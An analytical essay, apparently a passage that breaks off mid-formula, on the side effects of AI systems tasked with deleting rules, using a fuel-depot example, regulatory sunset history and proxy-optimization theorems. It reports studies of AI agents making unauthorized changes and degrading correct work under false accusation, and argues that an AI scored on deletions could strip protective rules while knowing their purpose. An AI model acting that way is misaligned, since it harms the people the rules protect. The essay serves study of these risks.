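# Side effects of AI systems that remove constraints they do not understand

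## Constraints, deletion objectives and side effects

Organizations accumulate rules and occasionally try to remove some. People have done most of this work, though US agencies have recently given part of it to AI tools. Suppose the owner of a fuel depot asks a reviewer, such as a consultant or an AI system, to cut the depot's rulebook by half. For each rule, the reviewer has the text and an estimate of what compliance costs. One rule requires a second worker to confirm the level in a tank before anyone refills it, which takes twenty minutes each time. The file doesn't mention the overflows this check has prevented, because an overflow that never happened leaves no record. The reviewer therefore sees a cost and no benefit, and will delete the rule to meet the target.

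A *constraint* is a rule, check or limit that forbids some actions or sets conditions on them. The second-worker rule is one, and so is a test that a program must pass before release. The *burden* of a constraint is the time, money or effort needed to follow it, here the twenty minutes. Its *protective value* is the expected harm that it prevents: if the second worker stops one overflow every ten years, and an overflow does $1 million of damage, the rule is worth $100,000 a year. Official documents often acknowledge both. The White House (2012), in an executive order on regulatory burdens, called regulations indispensable to public health and safety and, in the same sentence, a source of significant costs. The burden is much easier to observe, because the people who bear it can time it and complain about it. Protective value has to be estimated, because it is the difference between what happened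 and what would have happened without the constraint.

A *deletion objective* is a goal, such as "cut the rulebook by half", that scores a system by how many constraints it removes, or by how much of their text or cost it removes. Governments announce deregulation plans in similar terms. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reported that the US regulatory plan for 2026 targeted 702 federal rules and projected $1.5 trillion in cost savings. Neither number measures how much protection would be lost with the rules.

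Both numbers are *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what people want. *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Leahey, 2026) uses another, a count of regulatory "obligations" from a database of federal rules. Each obligation consists of an actor, a word such as "must" or "may not", and an action. The count can show whether a body of rules is growing, but it gives a duty to label a folder the same weight as a duty to close a valve.

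A *side effect* is a change that an agent causes and that its objective neither asks for nor counts. At the depot the side effect is the overflow that follows the deletion. The deletion itself is what the owner ordered. Some current research draws the line elsewhere. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 AI models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and defined "collateral damage" as

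CD = W \ A,

where W is the set of changes the agent made and A the set the user had authorized, plus a small allowance for bookkeeping. The models did such damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question before acting; on clear requests the share among successful runs was 4.1%. So a tester who checks only whether the task got done will miss some unwanted changes. At the depot, however, W \ A is empty. The owner gave permission to cut any rule, and an agent that cuts the second-worker rule has done nothing unauthorized. The benchmark measures compliance with permission and makes no attempt to measure harm, which is reasonable for office errands but would leave the depot's problem out of sight.

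The broader notion of a side effect is older. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrated it with a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way and the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything the robot might damage. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may therefore "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, and an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. The paper argued that side effects can be expected to be bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. One of its several tentative remedies was to penalize change to the environment, the idea behind later impact measures.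 It also attributed side effects to a faulty objective, a problem that would persist even with perfect learning and unlimited data, and distinguished them from accidents in which the objective is right but the system's beliefs are wrong.

Amodei and colleagues did not discuss rulebooks, so applying their argument to constraints is an inference. The argument is stronger for rules in one respect, because people wrote each rule on purpose, while a vase may be where it is by chance. The cases also differ in that the robot breaks the vase while pursuing another goal, whereas a deletion objective rewards the removal itself.

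### Misreading, indifference and combination

Harmful deletions can come about in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

In a *misreading*, the reviewer cares about protective value but misjudges it. The reviewer at the depot might suppose that the second-worker rule dates from a time when gauges were unreliable and has no use now. In the terms of the 2016 paper, this reviewer has a sound objective but mistaken beliefs. Better information helps, because this reviewer would keep the rule after seeing the near misses.

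In a case of *indifference*, the reviewer knows what the rule prevents and deletes the rule anyway, because the score does not count overflows. Neither the accident file nor greater intelligence changes this reviewer's decision. The two failures can look identical from outside, since both remove a useful rule. One way to tell them apart is to supply the missing facts and see whether the decision changes.

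Some evidence suggests that current models can have the relevant knowledge without acting on it. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models which security checks a DNS resolver (the program that looks up internet addresses) needs, and then had the same models write one. Of the 14 models that produced a resolver, 13 named a particular check when asked, but all 42 programs lacked it. The specification had not mentioned that check, and when the researchers added it, the success rate of the corresponding attack fell from 100% to 34%. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents were falsely accused of mistakes in correct work and damaged that work in up to 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to confess and then make the change, while stronger ones often did the damage after recovering evidence that supported the original. Neither experiment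 gave the models a deletion objective, and an accusation is a different kind of pressure from a quota, but both suggest that knowing the reason for a safeguard is not enough to make an agent keep it.

The third failure is *combination*, in which each deletion is harmless or at least worth making on its own, but several together cause harm. Suppose that the depot's operators would overfill a tank ten times a year without safeguards. The second worker and an automatic alarm each miss 1% of these errors, independently of each other. An overflow costs $1 million, and each safeguard costs $150,000 a year to run.

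| Safeguards in place | Expected overflows per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Worker and alarm | 0.001 | $1,000 |
| Either one alone | 0.1 | $100,000 |
| Neither | 10 | $10,000,000 |

Removing one safeguard adds $99,000 of expected damage and saves $150,000, so a careful reviewer who weighs each safeguard against the existing rulebook will recommend deleting both. The depot then saves $300,000 a year and loses nearly $10 million. The reviewer read everything correctly and counted protective value in full, but evaluated the deletions separately and carried them out together. If the reviewer had deleted one safeguard and then reassessed, the other would have appeared indispensable.

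Real constraints may interact less neatly. When Li and colleagues deleted a stated rule from a specification, the programs that models wrote from it also did worse on other checks, though the counts were small. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found that unauthorized changes were about twice as common in tasks where the target was part of a thread or series, or had related records in another tool, as in the remaining tasks. Although neither result is an instance of the depot's arithmetic, both are reasons to doubt that one can delete a constraint without changing anything around it.

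### Chesterton's fence

The best-known advice against misreading a constraint is *Chesterton's fence*, the principle that one should learn why a constraint exists before removing it. It comes from "The Drift from Domesticity", a chapter of the English writer G. K. Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*. A reformer sees no use in a fence or gate across a road and proposes to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses for that reason, and tells the first to go away and think. Once the first reformer can say what the fence is for, he may get permission to destroy it. Chesterton argues that somebody built the fence expecting it to benefit someone, and that we cannot judge whether the reason was good until we know what it was.

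This claim concerns only the order of the steps, so removing the rule may still be justified. Chesterton went on to say that a person who knows a rule's origin and purpose may conclude that the purpose was bad, that it has become bad, or that the rule no longer serves it. In his example, Joan of Arc knew why women wore skirts and so had the best justification for not wearing one. A shorter version, that one should not take a fence down before knowing why it went up, omits the permission to remove it afterwards. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces that wording to a 1945 notebook in which John F. Kennedy attributed it to Chesterton.

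Chesterton's principle helps a reviewer with a deletion objective, but it has gaps. A fence may now protect against something other than what it was built for. A farmer may have put it up for cattle that are long gone, and it may now keep children off a railway line. A reviewer who learns only about the cattle will take it down. The principle also does little about indifference. Chesterton's reformer has to satisfy someone who controls the fence and cares about the answer. An AI system that can delete rules without approval, and is scored only on deletions, could correctly state the purpose of every rule and still delete them all.

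### Lookbacks and sunset provisions

Governments have two common procedures for removing rules, and the difference that matters here is what happens to a rule that nobody examines.

A *lookback*, or retrospective review, is a review of existing rules to decide which to keep, change or repeal. A standard American example is *Executive Order 13563*, which President Obama issued in January 2011. It gave agencies 120 days to submit a preliminary plan for periodically reviewing their significant regulations to decide whether to "modify, streamline, expand, or repeal" them. A review could lead an agency to expand a rule, so a lookback need not have a deletion objective. If an agency never reviewed a rule, the rule stayed in force.

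A *sunset provision* is a clause under which a law, rule or agency expires on a set date unless someone renews it. Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* distinguishes a clause within a single statute from a general sunset law, which requires regular review and reauthorization of government agencies or programs. Thirty-five US states passed general sunset laws in the 1970s and 1980s, beginning with Colorado in 1976. Texas followed in 1977. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does "Sunset" mean?*, an agency there expires on its set date unless legislators vote to keep it, and a renewal usually lasts 12 years. Before the vote, the agency evaluates itself, commission staff typically spend three to eight months on the review, and the commission holds a public hearing.

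The same device can apply to rules already in force. The White House's *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, an executive order of April 2025, directed a group of energy and environmental agencies to insert a "Conditional Sunset Date" into existing regulations, set one year after the rule inserting it took effect. An agency may extend the date if it first invites comment on the regulation's costs and benefits and then finds an extension warranted. It may grant repeated extensions, but none may set a date more than five years ahead.

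The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) responded in October 2025 by giving 53 regulations a one-year expiry date. FERC's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting* (2025) was a direct final rule, which takes effect unless someone files a significant adverse comment. Inaction was therefore enough both to add an expiry date and, a year later, to let the regulation lapse. FRTracker's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting* reports that one regulation drew a significant adverse comment and the Commission removed its expiry date. The others were due to lapse on December 5, 2026 unless the Commission extended them. The Department of Energy issued a similar direct final rule in May 2026 and withdrew it after adverse comments, as Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026)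 reports, though a companion proposal with the same goal remained.

The default can determine whether most rules survive. If an agency has 1,000 rules and enough staff to examine 100 of them, at least 900 rules survive under a lookback. With the same staff and knowledge, at least 900 lapse under a sunset provision, unless the agency renews them unread. A lookback will tend to leave useless rules in place, where they remain a burden, while a sunset provision will tend to drop useful rules that nobody spoke up for. An AI reviewer that cannot tell what a rule is for faces the same choice, and somebody has to decide in advance whether it will keep or remove such a rule.

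### Regulatory history as evidence

Research on side effects began with hypothetical robots, and AI tools with deletion tasks are too recent to have much of a track record. Regulatory review has a much longer record, with American states having run sunset reviews for half a century. The people who carried out reviews of this kind were often in a position similar to that of the depot's reviewer, with many rules, a deadline or a target, and better figures for burden than for protective value. According to the 2025 order, the Code of Federal Regulations approaches 200,000 pages, and regulations linger in such volume that "serious reexamination seldom occurs." The pressure to remove many at once has also grown. Revell reported $1.5 trillion in savings for the 2026 plan, compared with $211.8 billion the year before, which was itself a record.

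Few writers have connected this history with the research on side effects, so any lesson drawn from one for the other is an inference. The inference seems safest where the mechanism is the same, as when a reviewer has a quota and can see little of what the rules prevent. It is weaker where the outcome depended on politics or on a process slow enough to allow objections. An AI system might do worse than the human record suggests, because it can remove in an afternoon what a commission took years to remove. It might also do better, because it can read the whole file on every rule, which no agency's staff has had time to do.

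## Why counting deletions is a poor measure of improvement

Number the constraints in a rulebook from 1 to n, and let D be the set that a reviewer deletes. Let b(i) be the visible burden of constraint i, in dollars a year. A deletion objective asks for the set D that maximizes

B(D) = Σ b(i), summed over every i in D.

An objective that counts rules sets every b(i) to 1, and one that counts words sets it to the length of the rule. The owner of the rulebook presumably wants to maximize something else:

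V(D) = B(D) − P(D).

Here P(D) is the protective value lost, meaning the expected yearly harm after the deletions minus the expected yearly harm before them.

If every constraint imposes some burden, deleting the whole rulebook removes the most burden. But it yields the most net value only if no constraint or group of constraints provides enough protection to justify its burden. Under a quota of k deletions, maximizing the burden removed means deleting the k most burdensome constraints. That would be sensible if burden and protective value were unrelated, but some rules are burdensome because the hazard they address is large.

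The visible burden can also be too low, because it omits projects that a rule deterred people from starting. A reviewer who corrected only for hidden protective value might therefore delete too little. The larger difficulty is that P(D) is not additive.

### Rare harms

If a rule costs $1 million a year and prevents a $200 million loss that would otherwise occur once every 50 years on average, it saves an expected 2% of $200 million, or $4 million, a year. Deleting it therefore makes the owner $3 million a year worse off in expectation.

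While the rule is in force, the record contains no losses, just as it would if the rule were useless. Deleting the rule produces some evidence, but slowly. With a 2% chance of a loss each year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.98^10, or about 82%. In that case the reviewer can report $10 million saved and nothing lost, although the expected loss over the decade was $40 million.

That report should hardly change a careful reader's mind. Someone who began with even odds that the hazard was real would still put the probability at 45% after ten incident-free years without the rule. The rule's expected protective value would then be $1.8 million a year, which is more than it costs. That figure would fall below $1 million only after 55 incident-free years, so a trial suspension of a single rule of this kind can provide very little evidence about whether the rule is worth keeping.

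Pooling results from many sites that dropped the same rule makes the harm easier to detect. If 50 similar sites dropped it, one of them would suffer the loss in an average year, and the chance of a clean decade across all 50 would be about 1 in 24,000. But each loss that provides this evidence costs $200 million. Pooling across different rules helps less. A reviewer who deleted 100 unrelated rules with these numbers should expect two disasters a year, but each disaster would be evidence against only one deletion, and the others would still look like successes.

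### Safeguards that back each other up

The depot could have safely removed either the worker or the alarm, but not both. Two weaker safeguards illustrate how this affects the formula. Each costs $1 million a year and fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. A hazard arises once a year and costs $10 million if both fail.

With both rules in place, the expected loss is $0.1 million a year; with one it is $1 million, and with neither it is $10 million. Removing either rule alone saves $1 million and adds $0.9 million of expected loss, for a small net gain. Removing both saves $2 million but adds $9.9 million of expected loss, not the $1.8 million expected from adding their separate effects. A spreadsheet that gives each rule a single protective value therefore can't represent the pair, and a reviewer can't easily check every combination, because 1,000 rules make 499,500 pairs and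 even more groups of three.

Interactions between constraints can also make a reviewer too cautious. An alarm and the duty to answer it are each useless without the other. If together they prevent $1 million of harm a year and each costs $600,000 a year, each looks worth keeping when assessed alone, because removing either one would lose the full $1 million benefit. Removing both would save $1.2 million, which is $200,000 more than the harm they prevent.

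*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a railway. Two trains approach a junction with two switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight. Turning one train causes only a delay (0.7 or 0.4, depending on the train), but turning both causes a crash, worth 0. An AI system could assign the same values as people to the first three states and still give the crash the top score of 1.0. A tester who checked only those three would find nothing wrong.

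The paper proves that such objectives exist and makes no estimate of how often training would produce one. A deletion objective makes the problem less speculative. If each switch has a rule that keeps it set to straight, and an agent scores a point for each rule it removes, and every train then turns, the four states score 0, 1, 1 and 2, with the crash on top. Nobody needs to imagine an unlucky training run, because the objective has that ranking by design. (The application to deletion is an inference; Cross and colleagues do not discuss it.)

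### Why the lowest-ranked rules are better than they look

Suppose a reviewer estimates the net value of each rule, its protective value minus its burden, and deletes the rules with the lowest estimates. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. A rule is more likely to land at the bottom if the reviewer underestimated it, so the deleted rules will be worth more, on average, than the reviewer thought, even if the estimates for the whole rulebook are correct on average.

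This is the *optimizer's curse*, usually described as the disappointment of someone who picks the option with the highest estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options whose estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one. When all three options are actually worth zero, the highest estimate averages 0.85. When the true values are one unit apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the figure in the original 2006 paper. The effect grows with the number of options. With 30 equally good ones, the highest estimate averages about two standard deviations above the true value.

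Auctions produce the same effect, because the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) collects some of the evidence. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit.

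A hypothetical rulebook shows how the curse can affect a deletion programme. The true net values of its 1,000 rules are normally distributed, with a mean of $2 million a year and a standard deviation of $1 million, so about 23 of the rules do more harm than good. The reviewer's estimates of these values are right on average, but their errors also have a standard deviation of $1 million.

| What the reviewer deletes | Rules deleted | Average estimated value per rule | Average true value per rule |
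|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule with an estimate below zero | 79 | −$0.64 million | +$0.68 million |
| The lowest 100 | 100 | −$0.48 million | +$0.76 million |
| The lowest 500 | 500 | +$0.87 million | +$1.44 million |

In the first row, the reviewer follows the estimates in good faith, expects to gain about $50 million a year and loses about $54 million. A quota makes the loss larger. To reach 500 deletions, the reviewer has to remove hundreds of rules that look worth keeping even on the flawed estimates, at a true cost of about $718 million a year. The average error per deleted rule is smaller in the quota row because the selection is less strict, but the reviewer deletes many more rules.

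The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the group average, by more when the estimates are noisier. In this rulebook, each estimate should move halfway to the average. The reviewer would then delete only rules with a raw estimate below −$2 million, about two out of 1,000, for a slight net gain. Most of the 23 bad rules would remain, because nobody can tell them from the good ones without better information. Shrinking doesn't help under a quota when all estimates are equally noisy, because it leaves their order unchanged and the reviewer still deletes the same 500 rules.

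The example depends heavily on the assumption that the average rule is worth $2 million. If the average were zero, deleting the lowest 500 would be the right decision. The estimated gain would be $1.13 million a year for each deletion, and the actual gain would be $0.56 million. The optimizer's curse is therefore a reason to expect a worse result from a large cut than the estimates suggest, but it does not show that the cut must do harm. Whether it does depends on how good the average rule is, which is much of what people disagree about when they argue over deregulation.

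Companies that run many experiments can estimate this average from past results. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe the problem at Meta, where staff use the same online experiments to choose changes and to measure their effects. The bias grows with noisier results and stricter selection. In a 2026 paper with the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues report that a form of shrinkage tailored to each experiment reduced the bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and on the company's own data. People who review rules rarely have comparable data, because few organizations have measured what their deleted rules were worth. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to choose well or to know what the chosen option is worth. A ministry may therefore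 need one correction when choosing rules to repeal and another when forecasting the savings.

Real estimates also differ in how noisy they are. Estimates are probably noisiest for rules against rare disasters, and the items with the noisiest estimates tend to land near the top or bottom of a ranking. A reviewer who deletes from the bottom will therefore find too many of these rules there. Shrinkage does change the order when noise differs, because it pulls noisier estimates further toward the average. *Decision System Engineering* notes that this reverses the pattern, so the noisiest items tend to land near the middle.

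Assuming that errors are normally distributed is also fairly optimistic. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a measure M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error independent of it. With normal errors, the link between M and G weakens only very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that extreme errors are relatively common, M and G can be negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. For thick tails, the paper's rule of thumb is that a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal justifies selecting no more strictly than roughly the top half, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

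The protective value of rules may well have a thick tail, since a few rules prevent disasters and many prevent nuisances. But the assumption of independence looks wrong for a rulebook, because the biggest errors are likely to concern the rules whose deletion does the most damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worst case closer to this, in which the error has its thickest tail where the goal is lowest. Stricter selection can then make the expected outcome worse without limit, even though the errors average zero.

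### Slack constraints and shadow prices

Some constraints seem to do nothing because nobody currently wants to do what they forbid. Economists describe this with *shadow prices*. The shadow price of a limit is how much the best achievable result would improve if the limit were one unit looser. A constraint *binds* if the best plan reaches the limit. Otherwise it is *slack*, and its shadow price is zero.

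Suppose a fuel depot has a tank that holds 100,000 litres, a rule against filling it beyond 90,000, and a profit of ten cents on each litre stored. In an ordinary month customers need 70,000 litres, so the rule doesn't bind and raising the limit by a litre would earn nothing. In a shortage the operator wants to fill the tank completely, so the rule binds and raising the limit by a litre would earn ten cents, which is the rule's shadow price. The empty space also matters then, because fuel expands as it warms. A reviewer with data only from ordinary months would see a rule that had never changed anyone's behaviour.

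A slack rule, one that doesn't currently limit what anyone does, is an ideal target for a system scored on how many rules it deletes, because it counts as much as any other rule and nobody objects when it goes. A system scored on the dollar burden it removes gains little from deleting a slack rule, apart from any savings on paperwork. But that score can overstate the benefit of loosening a rule that binds hard, because the rule's high shadow price counts what the operator would gain from a looser limit but not what the neighbours would lose.

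Whether a constraint is slack also depends on the other constraints. If a new rule on deliveries keeps the stock below 80,000 litres, the fill limit becomes slack even in a shortage, and a reviewer could correctly call it redundant. A second reviewer, looking for rules with a high shadow price, might then delete the delivery rule. In a convex optimization problem, removing every slack constraint does not change the best plan, but only as long as conditions and the remaining constraints stay the same. Asking when a rule would bind is therefore more useful than asking whether it binds now.

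### A theorem about objectives that leave something out

These are all specific ways B can mislead. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about objectives that omit something people value.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are scarce, so a state is possible only if the resources it requires stay within a limit, and raising any attribute requires more of them. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy for this utility that rises with some attributes and leaves out at least one. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and eventually maximizes the proxy.

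If the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

That outcome may or may not be bad. A second theorem gives the condition under which it can be arbitrarily bad. For any level of utility, however low, optimizing any such proxy will eventually bring true utility down to that level or below if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. This is guaranteed exactly when, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a *compact* set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must make the world either infeasible or undesirable.

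The paper illustrates this with a recommender system and four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy contained revenue and engagement quality, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Using any other pair as the proxy also led to a loss of true utility in the end.

A deletion task meets some of these assumptions. The score includes relief from burden and omits protection, and people want more of both. The early rise fits too, because the reviewer can begin with useless rules, whose removal costs nothing. Other assumptions fail:

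- Rules are discrete, so there is no smooth path from one state to the next.
- A reviewer who has deleted everything has nothing left to trade away. Habit, liability and ordinary prudence still provide some protection, so protection need not reach its floor.
- A quota may stop the process early, whereas the theorem concerns a robot that carries on until the proxy can rise no further.
- The damage at a fuel depot has a limit, and the second theorem requires utility that can fall without limit.

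The theorem's conclusion that things get arbitrarily bad therefore does not apply to most deletion tasks. The formula does imply the weaker conclusion that, with no quota and a positive burden on every rule, the highest-scoring action is to delete the whole rulebook, which also removes all the protection it gave.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on the same model, Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the neglected attribute can fall only to its floor, so the gain in the other attribute may outweigh the loss. In one of Neth's examples, a world with two equally important attributes starts at 2 and 2, for a true utility of 4. Maximizing the first attribute alone raises true utility to about 4.25, even though compactness holds. The same process makes a world that starts at 3 and 3 worse off. The condition is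 too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if no ideal state has every ignored attribute at its minimum. *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state that minimizes that attribute is worse than today's state. Neth connects the second condition with Chesterton's fence because it assumes there is some reason for the way things are.

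Both conditions become simple when the only possible changes are deletions and the ignored attribute is the protection that the rules provide. Minimal Balance then means that at least some rules are worth keeping, so deleting everything misses the best result. This is true of almost any rulebook. Actual Balance means that the rulebook as a whole prevents more harm than it causes, so deleting everything is worse than doing nothing. Whether this is true is an empirical question, and it would be false for a sufficiently bad rulebook.

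The pair of weak safeguards satisfies both conditions. Deleting one gains $0.1 million a year, and deleting both loses $7.9 million. Neth defines *actual proxy loss* as the shortfall from the status quo, here $7.9 million, and *ideal proxy loss* as the shortfall from the best possible state, here $8 million. Better information is worth buying if it costs less than the ideal loss, so the owner should be willing to pay up to $8 million a year for a proper assessment instead of counting deletions.

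Putting protective value into the score would help, but Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy can include every attribute people value and still lead to a poor outcome if it trades them off at the wrong rate. In their example, a restaurant's AI system optimizes for both meals served and customer satisfaction, and may sacrifice satisfaction completely. How wrong the rate must be depends on the case. With the two safeguards, a reviewer who accounts for their interaction will delete both only after undervaluing protection more than ninefold. A rough estimate of protective value may therefore be much better than none.

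Another option is to limit the system. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. In their model, catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, random behaviour is safe, and restricting an AI system's capabilities by the right amount yields valuable outcomes even under a wrong objective. The reassuring results apply poorly to deletion, because removing a rule takes permission and hardly any skill. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each of the two safeguards would delete both a quarter of the time. Limiting how much the system may delete therefore seems more relevant here than limiting its capabilities.

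Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest letting the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. Near the starting point, a proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most will improve true utility, provided that the robot wastes no resources, and the person can replace it before it goes wrong. Neth objects that this requires people to measure the things they used a proxy to avoid measuring, and considers a less demanding policy of optimizing until things start to get worse and then stopping. Neth acknowledges that the damage may be hard to see or slow to appear. If an owner following this policy deleted the rule against a one-in-50-years loss, the first sign of trouble would be the $200 million loss itself, and the owner would have an even chance of waiting at least 34 years for it.

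## What it takes to know what a constraint is for

A reviewer who cannot wait for a $200 million loss has to estimate how much a rule protects before deleting it, and reading the rule is only a start. A reviewer may know at least five things about a constraint: its wording, its legal authority, the reason given when it was adopted, its current effects, and how it works with other constraints.

Suppose the fuel depot has a rule against unloading tankers in the middle of the afternoon.

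| What one may know | The answer at the depot | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | No tanker may unload between 3 p.m. and 4 p.m. | The rulebook |
| Legal authority | The county fire code lets the fire marshal set unloading hours | The fire code |
| Reason given at adoption | In 1991 the marshal wanted trucks off the road while children walked home from school | An old memo |
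| What it causes now | The school closed in 2010. The depot loses an hour of unloading a day, and staff use the quiet hour to test the overflow alarm | The depot itself, or its staff |
| How it works with other constraints | Another rule requires a daily alarm test while no tanker is unloading, and tankers unload at every other hour of the working day | Both rules, read beside the work schedule |

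Someone who knows only the rule's wording and the authority behind it can tell that the rule is clear and valid. The memo makes deleting the rule look even better, because the school has gone. But if the reviewer deletes it, tankers will unload all day and staff will start to skip the alarm test, which the rulebook will still require.

Reading the rule more carefully would not show whether it is safe to delete. A second depot might have the same rule, word for word, from the same marshal, but test its alarm at night. Deleting the rule there would do no harm. Because deleting the rule has different effects at the two depots, no method that considers only its wording and who issued it can be right about both.

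Lawyers' methods of interpretation cover part of this list. *JUREX-4E* (2025), a knowledge base for legal reasoning, defines four of them. Literal interpretation uses the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation uses a provision's place among related norms, purposive interpretation uses the statute's structure and goals to infer the provision's objective purpose, and historical interpretation uses drafts and debates. None of the four involves visiting the depot. Systematic interpretation comes closest to the last row of the table, but it deals with logical connections between norms, and the unloading rule and the alarm test are linked only by the work schedule.

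Even the easier kinds of knowledge take some work to acquire. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five AI models judge whether the same responses complied with the same rules, and their judgments sometimes differed. Most models read rules broadly by default, but this varied from rule to rule. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that to find the official reason for a law, an AI system must consult preparatory works such as government bills and then check whether Parliament amended the text. If it did, the reasoning in a committee report replaces the original reasoning.

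### Four hard cases

Occupational licences provide some real examples. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) describes the few licences that states have abolished and several that courts have narrowed.

Minnesota began to regulate watchmakers in 1943 and later required a licence, for which applicants had to serve an apprenticeship and pass an examination. The state repealed the law in 1983, when fewer than 100 watchmakers remained. That number alone doesn't establish that the licence had lost its purpose. Fewer watchmakers means fewer customers to protect and fewer people who bear the burden of licensing, but each remaining customer can still lose a good watch to a bad repair. The cost of running a board of examiners, however, doesn't shrink in proportion. The best case for repeal is therefore that the total benefit had fallen below this largely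 fixed cost, and checking it would require knowing how many watches people still had repaired and how much damage bad repairs did. The number of practitioners can also recover. Virginia stopped licensing naturopaths, who practise a form of alternative medicine, in 1972, partly because it had only four of them. By 2005 public interest had revived enough for a review of whether to license them again.

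In Colorado, the licence for egg candlers still had a purpose, but something else served it. The state had licensed candlers, who hold eggs up to a light to check their contents, since 1956. A 1994 sunset review recommended ending the licence because candlers were declining in number and already worked for wholesalers with "an economic interest" in selling eggs that met all standards and grades. The legislature agreed, and Colorado has not tried to bring the licence back. Identifying a substitute is a better argument than counting candlers, but it makes the substitute more important. Wholesalers presumably want to meet the grades partly because the state sets and enforces them. If a later reviewer abolished the grading rules because competent candlers made them unnecessary, each deletion would rely on a safeguard that the other had removed.

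A stated reason can also be a pretext for limiting competition. Louisiana allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. When monks near New Orleans began to sell handmade ones, the state board ordered them to stop, and the monks sued and won. In Utah, anyone who braided hair for a living needed a licence that took 2,000 hours of training, although most cosmetology schools do not teach braiding. A federal judge ruled in 2012 that the scheme was irrational because it had so little to do with braiding or with its "minimal threats to public health and safety". The ruling suggests that one way to look for a pretext is to compare what a rule requires with what its stated reason would require. The Utah legislature then exempted braiders and kept the licence for other hair workers. This change would not raise a score based on the number of rules deleted.

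A bad motive doesn't show that a rule is useless. A rule meant to keep out competitors may also keep out some incompetent ones. Federal courts struck down rules on casket sales in Mississippi and Tennessee but upheld a similar one in Oklahoma. A reviewer who discovers a pretext has reason to discount the official explanation but still has to find out what the rule does.

Finally, a rule may come to serve a purpose that nobody intended. Colorado's supreme court struck down the state's licence for private investigators in 1977 because the statute did not make its scope clear. In 2011 the state considered an application for new regulation, on the grounds that it would keep out "charlatans, liars, cheats and criminals" and help investigators get access to motor vehicle records, court documents and other sensitive information. The second benefit has little to do with protecting clients. If record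 offices are more willing to trust people with licences, a licence becomes a credential, whether or not its designers thought of that. Licences also bring in fees, and critics of a 2012 bill to end several licences in Indiana said that the state would lose more than $1 million in revenue. Lost revenue is not protective value as defined here, but a reviewer who asks only why a rule exists will miss the people who now depend on it.

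### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have tried to recover this kind of missing information with algorithms. Their experiments do not involve written rules, so the claims below about rulebooks are inferences.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, somebody has probably been walking around it. Their algorithm needs a snapshot of the world, a model of how each action changes it, and a list of features that people might care about, such as the number of broken vases. It also needs assumptions about where a person, called Alice, started and how long she has been acting. It then proceeds as follows:

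1. Guess how much Alice values each feature.
2. Simulate her past under that guess, assuming that she usually but not always chooses the better action, and calculate how likely she was to leave the world as it is now.
3. Adjust the guess to make the present state more likely, and repeat.
4. Combine the inferred values with the task that the robot has been given.

In symbols, the algorithm looks for the values θ that maximize

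p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ),

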